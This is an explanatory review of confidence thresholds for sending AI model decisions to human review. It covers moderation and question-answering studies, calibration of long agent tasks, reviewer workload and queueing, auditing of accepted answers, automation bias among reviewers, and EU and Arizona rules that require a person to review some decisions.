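In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested escalation in content moderation, where a model decides whether a post breaks a rule. They used 1,680 English texts labelled for categories such as hate and violence, and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. To estimate whether each decision was right, a trained classifier used the model's token probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether it had marked the evidence or the rule as inconclusive. For each model, the test sets contained about 900 decisions on text and 300 on video, and were built so that 15% of the decisions were wrong.

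The table gives the share of decisions sent to review and the share of those that were wrong. The second share is calculated from the number of escalations and the F1 scores, which measure how well the gate identified right and wrong decisions.

| Model | Text: reviewed | Text: errors caught | Video: reviewed | Video: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 16% | 74% | 27% | 84% |
| gpt-4o | 17% | 66% | 13% | 44% |
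| gpt-4.1-mini | 24% | 87% | 13% | 44% |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 25% | 79% | 7% | 18% |
| gemini-2.0-flash-lite | 18% | 76% | 21% | 44% |
| gemini-2.0-flash-001 | 26% | 85% | 5% | 15% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 80% | 22% | 56% |

Reviewing a random share of decisions would catch the same share of errors. On text, the gate caught three to five times as many errors as random review would have, and on video, two to three times as many. The video results are less certain because each test set had only 45 errors.

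A simpler rule, which sends a decision to review when the probability of the chosen label is below a threshold, also beat random review. For gpt-4o-mini on text, it sent 38% of decisions to review and caught about 85% of the errors. The trained classifier sent fewer than half as many decisions to review but missed more errors.

The gate saved much less money than the published figures imply. Bachar and colleagues report that gpt-4o-mini on text cost $38 with the gate, compared with $127 for trusting every decision. However, their formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, because it leaves the error out of the cost of missed errors and then also subtracts its cost from the total. If each saving is counted once, the gate costs between $120 and $130, about the same as having no gate.

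A review in this study cost 64% of the estimated business loss from an error, so by the cost rule, reviewing a group of decisions pays only if at least 64% of them are wrong. About 68% of the text decisions sent to review for gpt-4o-mini were wrong, but the figure was between 47% and 64% for the other models on text and lower still on video. A gate can therefore cost more than it saves even when it is far better than random review. If an error cost two and a half times as much as a review, the gate would save money for all seven models on text.

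All nine models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so it is unclear how well this gate would work with newer ones.

### Difficult questions from many fields

In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested a separate small model that reads a question and an answer and estimates whether the answer is right. It works with closed models because it doesn't need their token probabilities or internal states. They trained it on 32,419 answers that seven language models gave to questions from 20 benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, chemistry, law and finance and include questions about photographs. They chose questions that strong models often get wrong, and about 52% of the 1,953 test answers were right.

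Coverage is reported for three of the seven models. In the last two rows of the table, the gate accepts only answers in the highest of three confidence tiers and sends the rest to review.

| | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage with at most 10% errors | 29% | 35% | 27% |
| Coverage with at most 5% errors | 14% | 17% | 21% |
| Sent to review with three tiers | 65% | 57% | 66% |
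| Errors caught with three tiers | 91% | 88% | 93% |

Coverage was about 30% for a model that was right only about half the time. A deployer whose model is usually right could expect to accept more of its answers.

Hayes and colleagues also report that, to reach 95% accuracy after review, people have to check 79% of answers if they start with the least confident, and 100% if they check in random order. Both figures are higher than necessary if reviewers correct every error. Checking a random 90% would leave a tenth of the errors, or slightly under 5% of all answers. With the three tiers, errors among the accepted answers make up between 3.5% and 4.9% of all answers, so checking the other 57% to 66% is enough. By this calculation, the gate reduces the share of answers people have to check by more than the reported 21 percentage points.

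Part of this advantage comes from distinguishing hard benchmarks from easy ones. Accuracy ranged from 17% on one benchmark to 88% on another, and the small model received the benchmark's name with each question. Without the names of the benchmark and the answering model, its AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.813. To remove the effect of difficulty, Hayes and colleagues compared answers to the same question, using questions that some models had answered correctly and others incorrectly. The small model still ranked right answers above wrong ones, with an average within-question AUROC of 0.73.

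How well it works depends heavily on the task:

| Benchmark | Answers | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (maths, coding, reasoning) | 91 | 64% | 0.96 |
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | 114 | 42% | 0.94 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 120 | 21% | 0.77 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 90 | 71% | 0.65 |
| CharXiv (charts in scientific papers) | 118 | 68% | 0.65 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, questions with images | 58 | 19% | 0.56 |

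On the image questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the gate would have done little better than random review. The samples are small, but the difference between the best and worst benchmarks is too large to be due to chance. A deployer who sends only science questions to a model should expect a much smaller benefit than the pooled AUROC of 0.863 implies.

Other scores did worse on the same test. The models' own stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.61, and GPT-5-mini acting as a judge had 0.53. On the text questions, Jev had 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the trained model. Jev was judging answers that other models had written, so the test did not measure its confidence in its own decisions.

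For newer models, there are figures for how well the gate ranks answers, but not for how many it could accept at 90% accuracy. AUROC, the ranking measure, was between 0.85 and 0.86 for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3, which supplied some of the training answers. It was 0.80 on 380 answers from GPT-6 Astra, whose answers were not used in training. These results suggest that the gate would beat random review for all five models.

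### Tasks where confidence helps little

Confidence thresholds may work less well for software tasks than for question answering. *Does Confidence-Gating Work?*, a study that its author summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on GSM8K, MMLU, TruthfulQA and SWE-bench Verified, in which models have to fix bugs in real software. Confidence was a useful guide to errors on the structured question-answering tasks but of little value on the software task.

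On the software task, a confidence threshold would have had little advantage over random review. The author trusts the difference between tasks more than the exact estimates, which may not hold for other models and benchmarks. A comparison of confidence with agreement between repeated answers used only 110 decisions and is exploratory. Both models tested are well behind current coding models, so the result needs repeating before a deployer relies on it.

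*A benchmark for whether AI agent actions can be gated*, a funding request from a developer of gating software, describes a larger test on chat answers. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 over 321,105 answers from 15 models, ranging from 0.57 for Mixtral to 0.83 for GPT-4o. The developer looked for evidence that the same approach works for actions such as sending an email or moving money, and found none. The request is a weak source because the developer is seeking money to fill that gap, but it illustrates how much of the evidence concerns questions with a single answer.

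Sending low-confidence answers to people can also fail because people do worse on them than the model. In *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a model's confidence was distributed similarly for right and wrong answers. People working without help got 28.4% of the low-confidence cases right, compared with 37.7% for the model, so handing those cases over would have lowered accuracy. Assistance based on the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy to 38.3%, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions rather than caught the model's errors.

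### Direct comparisons with a random gate

Some tests compare escalating cases by confidence with escalating them at random, though they send the cases to something other than a person. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), Jev checks whether retrieved documents support a claim, and the claims on which its confidence is low go to a larger language model. Choosing claims by confidence did better than sending the same share at random at all six shares tested, by 0.65 to 2.51 points, but the difference was clearly larger than chance at only one share. The researchers had selected that share for its good result, so it may overstate the benefit.

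The random gate was hard to beat because escalating any claims helped. When it sent 30.9% of claims to the larger model, the system scored 73.36 and cost $2.81 per thousand claims, compared with 73.83 and $8.93 when every claim went to the larger model. The scores differed by well less than the margin of error, so most of the saving came from using the larger model less often, regardless of which claims it received. Without the random gate for comparison, readers would probably have credited that saving to the confidence score.

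*MLE-World* (2026) tests an agent that designs machine-learning experiments and can either run each one or rely on a prediction of its result. It compares a rule that makes this choice based on confidence with one that chooses at random with equal probability, using 51 trials for each. The agent spent 4.49 hours per trial running experiments with the confidence rule and 5.54 hours with the random rule, with no detectable difference in the quality of the final result. Because the number of experiments run also differed, this shows that the confidence rule saved time, but not that it was better at selecting which experiments to run.

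Small tests often can't show whether a gate works. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) explains that a gate can improve an outcome only where the original answer was wrong, so the number of original errors limits the improvement a test can detect. For a paired comparison to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, at least six pairs must differ, all in the same direction. If a model makes only five errors on a task, even a gate that catches all of them can't produce a significant result.

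Ties in confidence can also change a test's result. If reviewers have time for only some of the answers with the same confidence, the choice among them is effectively random. A test that happens to list the incorrect answers first will make escalation look more effective than it is.

### Letting the model decide whether to escalate

A developer can ask a model whether to act or hand the decision to a person, instead of comparing a confidence score with a threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models this way. A model can escalate too rarely because it overestimates its accuracy or because it acts even when its estimated accuracy is low, and the study separates these two causes.

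The main tasks were to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each model made a prediction, was shown that prediction again, and chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most runs the prompt also contained a statistic, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved.

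DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave the model a statistic on how accurate a prediction was likely to be. They plotted the escalation rate against this stated accuracy and found the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. They then removed the statistic and used the new escalation rate to infer the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

Suppose a model escalates 60% of cases when the prompt implies 70% accuracy, and 20% when it implies 90%. A straight line between these points crosses 50% escalation at an accuracy of 75%, which is the implicit threshold. If the model escalates 30% of cases without the statistic, the same line gives a self-estimated accuracy of 85%. If the model is actually right 78% of the time, it is overconfident by 7 points.

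Implicit thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, a model would escalate more than half its decisions even if the prompt implied that its decisions were always right. Size and model family did not predict the threshold. For example, GPT-5-nano's threshold was 91%, 38 points higher than GPT-5-mini's.

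The models' estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, estimating 80% when its accuracy was 78%, but only because its errors cancelled out. In individual conditions, it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments. It would therefore tend to send reviewers too many loan decisions and too few comments.

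These estimates depend on a straight line fitted to noisy data, and some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose. They also depend on the model treating its own sense of its accuracy the same way it treats an accuracy figure in the prompt, which the study can't verify.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to change the models' behaviour. They told the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% confidence the right threshold for answering, and let them reason at greater length. The table shows how often each model made the choice that this threshold requires.

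| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone did not help Qwen3.5-9B, because the model made more accurate predictions but also escalated less. Bachar and colleagues found a similar problem in content moderation: asking models to reason step by step raised their confidence without improving calibration.

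Fine-tuning worked best. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice almost every time, even on the film task, which it had not been trained on. When the prompt didn't state the accuracy, the model produced its own figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time when an error cost four times as much as an escalation. The model had learned the arithmetic, which ordinary software could do just as well, but not how to estimate its own accuracy.

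The study did not compare the models with a baseline that escalates predictions at random. Every model escalated less when the prompt implied higher accuracy, so its choices were better than random when it had that information. The published results do not show whether the models escalated their wrong predictions more often than their right ones when they lacked that information.

### Long agent tasks

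An agent's task can take many steps, such as opening pages, running commands and editing files. High confidence in every step does not imply high confidence in the whole task. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of being right and the agent can't recover from a mistake, the task succeeds only 36% of the time. Yet a confidence threshold of 0.9, applied to each step separately, would accept all 20 without human review.

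Real steps are not independent, and agents sometimes correct their mistakes, so multiplying the probabilities is only a rough guide. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares three other ways to summarise a run: the last step's confidence, the average confidence and the lowest confidence. Suppose an agent has a confidence of 0.99 on 19 steps and 0.30 on one in the middle. The last step gives 0.99 and the average is 0.96, so the run would go to a person only if the lowest value were used. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that existing methods typically use only the final action. Those methods would miss the doubtful step in this example.

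A mistake may also have no visible effect until later. An agent that enters the wrong date for a hotel can complete the rest of the booking without trouble, and its confidence may rise as it goes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that whether a step achieved its purpose can depend on what happens afterwards, so someone who labels steps has to decide what counts as success. Confidence scores that are well calibrated against labels for individual steps may still be poorly calibrated for the final outcome.

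The same paper describes a problem with measuring calibration partway through a run. Only runs still going at step 20 can supply data for that step. If easy tasks usually finish sooner, the remaining runs will mostly be on difficult tasks, and a correction fitted on all runs at step 5 may be wrong for them. A builder who wants to stop runs at several points therefore has to check calibration at each point.

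In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents were overconfident throughout long tasks. Halfway through, their mean confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded, and ECE was 0.46. At the end, mean confidence was 65% and ECE was 0.34. At both points ECE equals the gap between mean confidence and the success rate, so the agents were overconfident at nearly every confidence level. Recalibration could lower all the confidence scores, but the paper's main conclusion is that early uncertainty does not predict which runs will fail. A gate that stopped uncertain runs early would therefore do no better than one that stopped runs at random, and a gate at the end can't undo an email or a payment that has already been sent.

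Training can improve an agent's early confidence estimates, but mostly by teaching it which tasks are hard. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household, to match its confidence at each step to the final outcome. Training cut ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the success rate. From its first step, the trained agent could recognise tasks it was likely to fail. It was much less able to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task, although some early signs appeared in TextWorld, a set of text games. This confidence could help a deployer decide which tasks to give to people from the start, but would be less useful for deciding when to interrupt a run.

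Using confidence to decide which individual steps to escalate has had mixed results. When Hayes and colleagues applied their small model to individual reasoning steps, its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance. *Critic Experience Bank* (2026) reported better results with a method designed for steps, tested on GPT-5.4 performing tasks on live websites. AUROC was 0.76 when fixed rules judged which steps were right, and 0.67 when a more permissive language model did. The paper also simulates a reviewer who corrects the least confident steps, but it does not rerun the task after each correction, so the simulation leaves out how a corrected step could change every page that follows on a real website.

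The benefit of escalation also depends on how often reviewers succeed. *READY or Not* (2026) tests business agents that send a case to a person when their stated confidence falls below a threshold. The main analysis assumes that people resolve 90% of the cases they receive. Lowering this assumed rate to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to review by 23 percentage points, and 311 of the 496 policies tested then sent every case to a person.

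## Running human review behind the threshold

After launch, the threshold determines how much work reviewers get. Suppose a system receives 10,000 requests a day and escalates 20% of them, and each review takes 4 minutes. That makes 2,000 reviews, or about 133 hours of work a day. Seventeen people reviewing for eight hours each can cover 136 hours.

### When reviews exceed capacity

A queue stays finite only if reviewers can finish cases faster than new ones arrive. If $\lambda$ requests arrive per hour, the gate escalates a share $q$ of them, and $k$ reviewers each complete $\mu$ cases per hour, the condition is

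$$\lambda q < k\mu$$

In the example, 250 cases arrive per hour over an eight-hour day, and 17 reviewers can complete 255 per hour. That leaves little slack for uneven arrivals and cases that take longer than average. A standard queueing model with random arrival and review times gives a long-run average wait of about 11 minutes with 17 reviewers and under half a minute with 20.

Suppose a new task makes up a quarter of the 10,000 requests, and the deployer sends all its answers to review because nobody has tested the model on it. Reviewers get those 2,500 answers plus 20% of the other 7,500. This doubles the escalated share to 40% and the work to 267 hours a day. The same 17 people fall another 131 hours behind each day, so after five days the backlog is about 650 hours. By Little's law, which *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies to the review of AI output, the expected wait is the backlog divided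 by the rate at which reviewers clear it. A case that arrives on the sixth day would wait nearly five working days.

A manager could clear the queue by lowering the threshold, but the software would then act on more wrong answers. In the sample report on invoices, product questions and complaints, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 would, per 10,000 requests, cut reviews from 3,200 to 950 and raise errors among the accepted answers from 385 to 835.

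| | Reviews saved | Extra errors accepted | Error rate among newly accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 1,200 | 150 | 12.5% |
| Product questions | 750 | 225 | 30% |
| Complaints | 300 | 75 | 25% |
| Total | 2,250 | 450 | 20% |

Lowering the threshold only for invoices would achieve more than half of the saving with a third of the extra errors. Any statistical guarantee for the old threshold would not apply to the new one. The change is also easy to forget, because the queue looks fine afterwards and reviewers no longer see the errors that get through.

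Lowering the threshold can still be right when waiting is expensive. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a review team as a queue and argue that the cheapest policy accepts more answers automatically as the backlog grows, because each new case delays those behind it. If that delay costs $d$, the cost rule becomes

$$p \ge 1-\frac{r+d}{e}-h$$

With the earlier costs of 5 per review and 50 per error, and with 4% of reviewed answers still wrong, the threshold falls from 0.86 with no queue to 0.80 when the delay costs 3. Lowering the threshold this way requires calibrated confidence on every task and a lower limit, which the deployer should set before a backlog puts pressure on the decision.

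Wang and Rachev show that if staying within a safety limit requires more reviews than the team can do, either the queue grows without end or the software exceeds the limit. The remedies are more reviewers or fewer requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance and, when cases exceed it, slowing the system, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) proposes raising the permitted error rate until the reviews fit the budget. The method's statistical guarantee then holds only at the higher error rate, so anyone who relies on the system needs to know about the change.

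The choice of model affects the workload too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison from *READY or Not* in which two systems differed by 0.3 points in accuracy. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one system needed human review for 39.2% of cases and the other for 29.6%. At 10,000 cases a day and 4 minutes each, the difference would be 64 hours of review a day.

Reviewers can find more errors in the same number of reviews when a better score is used to choose the answers they check. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests models on financial questions and assumes reviewers can check 20% of the answers. For Gemma-2-9B, choosing answers with a classifier trained on internal states caught 12.0 percentage points more of the errors than using the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true. The gain was 7.5 points for Qwen3-8B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier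 only matched a combination of scores taken from the model's output.

### Auditing accepted answers

If reviewers see only low-confidence answers, they may never see the errors on a task where the model is overconfident. In the two-task example, a gate at 0.9 accepts all 2,000 answers, so no reviewer sees the 180 errors on task B. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, call this selective sampling, because people label only the cases that the software sends them. They cite Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts a month for each reviewer.

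The remedy is to check a random sample of accepted answers from every task. Suppose that 6,000 of the 8,000 answers accepted each day in the capacity example come from task A and 2,000 from task B. Auditors check 10 from each task per day, which takes 80 minutes in total. After 20 working days, they have these results:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers per day | 6,000 | 2,000 |
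| Answers audited | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong answers found | 4 | 36 |
| Estimated selective error, with 95% interval | 2% (0.5% to 5%) | 18% (13% to 24%) |
| Estimated accepted errors per day | 120 | 360 |

The estimated error rate for all accepted answers is 480 / 8,000 = 6%, with a margin of about 2 percentage points. Dividing the 40 errors by the 400 audited answers would give 10%, which is too high because task B makes up half the audited answers but only a quarter of the accepted ones. The deployer could notice task B's high error rate after five days instead of waiting the full 20. By then, auditors would have found about 9 errors in 50 task B answers, whereas a selective error of 5% would produce two or three.

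This calculation requires a random sample. Lykouris and Weng's algorithm also sends some posts to review just to get their labels, but it picks posts whose labels are likely to improve later decisions. It queues at most one such post at a time so that these posts don't use up the reviewers' capacity. The labels help train a model, but the error rate on these posts does not estimate the error rate among accepted answers.

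Auditors' mistakes distort the estimate just as a grader's do. If auditors catch 80% of wrong answers and reject 2% of right ones, the error rate on task A will appear to be 3.6% instead of 2%. Having a second person check every rejected answer would remove most of the mistaken rejections with little extra work.

### New tasks, model changes and drift

When a request does not belong to any tested task, the gate should send it to a person, however confident the model is. According to PromptQL, TypeSafe suggests starting with automatic action above 0.9 and human review below 0.5. A deployer can't know whether those values suit a new task until people have labelled answers from that task.

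While people review every answer, the software can record which ones the gate would have accepted. PromptQL recommends this trial, called shadow mode, before any gate goes live. The reviewers' verdicts cover answers on both sides of the threshold, so they give the selective error without a separate audit. The gate can start accepting answers once there are enough labels to certify a threshold, which takes from about 60 to several hundred accepted answers.

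The new task in the capacity example gets 2,500 requests a day, so reviewers could collect those labels within days, and the doubled workload would be temporary. Collecting them for a task with 10 requests a day might take months, but permanently reviewing every request would take only 40 minutes a day.

After a change of model or prompt, the builder has to measure every task again. On tasks with fixed options, the right option for an old request is usually the same, so the builder can reuse much of the earlier labelling by running those requests through the new version and recalculating the results. On free-text tasks, the new answers have to be graded.

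PromptQL advises deployers to pin the model version, retest before upgrading, and require approval for changes to thresholds and question wording. If a service returns no version number, as with OpenAI's Decisions API, the builder can regularly resend a fixed set of requests and compare the decisions. A few will differ even if the model hasn't changed, as about 6% did for Yao and colleagues.

The deployer needs to log each request, along with the question wording, probabilities, model version, threshold and any human action, to trace problems afterwards. PromptQL also advises sending requests to people when the model's service is down. In the capacity example, a one-hour outage would add 1,000 reviews to the usual 250, or about 67 more hours of work, so requests that can wait should stay in storage until the service returns.

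Accuracy can also drift within a task while the software stays the same, for instance when suppliers adopt a new invoice layout. Suppose selective error on task A rises from 2% to 6%, and the deployer investigates whenever a month's 200 audited answers include nine or more errors. That rule gives a false alarm in about 2% of normal months and has about an 85% chance of detecting the rise after one full month. A change in the share of escalated requests can give an earlier warning because it needs no labels, but it will not reveal a drop in accuracy if the model's confidence stays the same.

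When a task shows signs of drift, the deployer should send more of its answers to review until new labels show where to set the threshold. Wang and Rachev reach the same conclusion for cases where the added risk of errors outweighs the added delay. The review team needs enough capacity for these periods. If reviews take 133 hours on a normal day and 267 during drift, and drift affects one day in ten, the average is about 147 hours a day. A team that can do 136 hours a day would keep up on normal days, but its backlog would grow over the year.

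### How accurate reviewers are

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Workers judged about two thirds of the figures correctly. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of figures that broke the definitions in the instructions, although those definitions appeared on every screen.

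Half the workers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer wrong figures than the other workers, but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall. When missing an error does more harm than making a needless correction, this is a reason to make rejecting an answer as easy as approving it. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect, and workers with favourable views of AI missed more errors than sceptics.

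Beck and colleagues did not test specialists, so their results may not apply to trained staff. The results also may not apply to audits in which almost every answer is right, because four of the seven scored figures were wrong.

Physicians also make mistakes when a model's advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. After 20 hours of training in AI use, they diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. Those given error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

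People can also reject too many correct answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of questions right alone and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answers, although the researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time. Explanations of the AI's answers did not raise participants' accuracy further.

One reviewer's verdict is an uncertain label. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently graded the same 60 test cases and agreed on 83.3% of them. Their kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.36. Builders can have two people grade some of the same answers to see how much to trust the labels.

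A backlog may lower the quality of reviews as well as delay them. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks under mental strain. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. This takes more of the reviewer's time, so a deployer might reserve it for audits and high-stakes decisions.

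Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for measuring their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent were confident while they missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting known errors in the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 40 out of 50, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 66% to 90%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones. A test with only spelling errors would have greatly overstated how reliably the workers in the emissions experiment applied definitions.

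The result can replace the assumed reviewer error rate in the cost rule. An optimistic assumption about reviewers can make a gate unsafe. In *READY or Not*, assuming better reviewers led to lower thresholds, and some of the resulting policies failed on new data.

### Showing reviewers the model's confidence

Studies of showing people an AI's confidence have mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the confidence agreed with the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, low confidence scores made clinicians trust the system less, agree with it less and take longer over a diagnosis. But in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people answered questions with AI help, confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to the AI's answer. Explanations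 that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

People can learn to correct for miscalibrated confidence scores. *Learning to Trust* (2026) had participants predict, from the confidence alone, whether an AI's answer was right. Their predictions improved over repeated trials when the scores were overconfident or underconfident, and even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. A reviewer who handles several tasks would have to learn a separate correction for each. Someone used to task A, where answers at 0.9 are right 98% of the time, could trust a score of 0.9 too much on task B.

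An accuracy estimate from other models may help reviewers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it containing planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic light for each case, based on the average judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial did not separate the effects of the rating and the benchmark figure, or test the model's own confidence.

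In an audit of accepted answers, every confidence score is high, so seeing the score gives the auditor little information and may encourage quick approval. Hiding the score until the auditor has decided avoids that risk.

### Where the law requires a person

In some cases, the law requires human review at any level of confidence. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. Providers must also enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier say that responsibility for this bias is divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers.

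Article 14 does not generally require a person to check each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, where a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt from the two-person check where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

These duties do not apply yet. A summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains that a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products.

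Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in effect since the end of June 2026, requires a health insurer's medical director to individually review each denial of a claim or prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. An earlier House version would have banned the use of AI for such denials, but the enacted law does not mention AI.

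Under the Arizona law, an insurer's software may not issue these denials by itself, even at a confidence of 0.99. The law does not put the same restriction on approvals, so a confidence gate has to treat the two outcomes differently. If an insurer proposes 500 such denials a day, all 500 go to the medical director, and lowering the threshold does not reduce that number.
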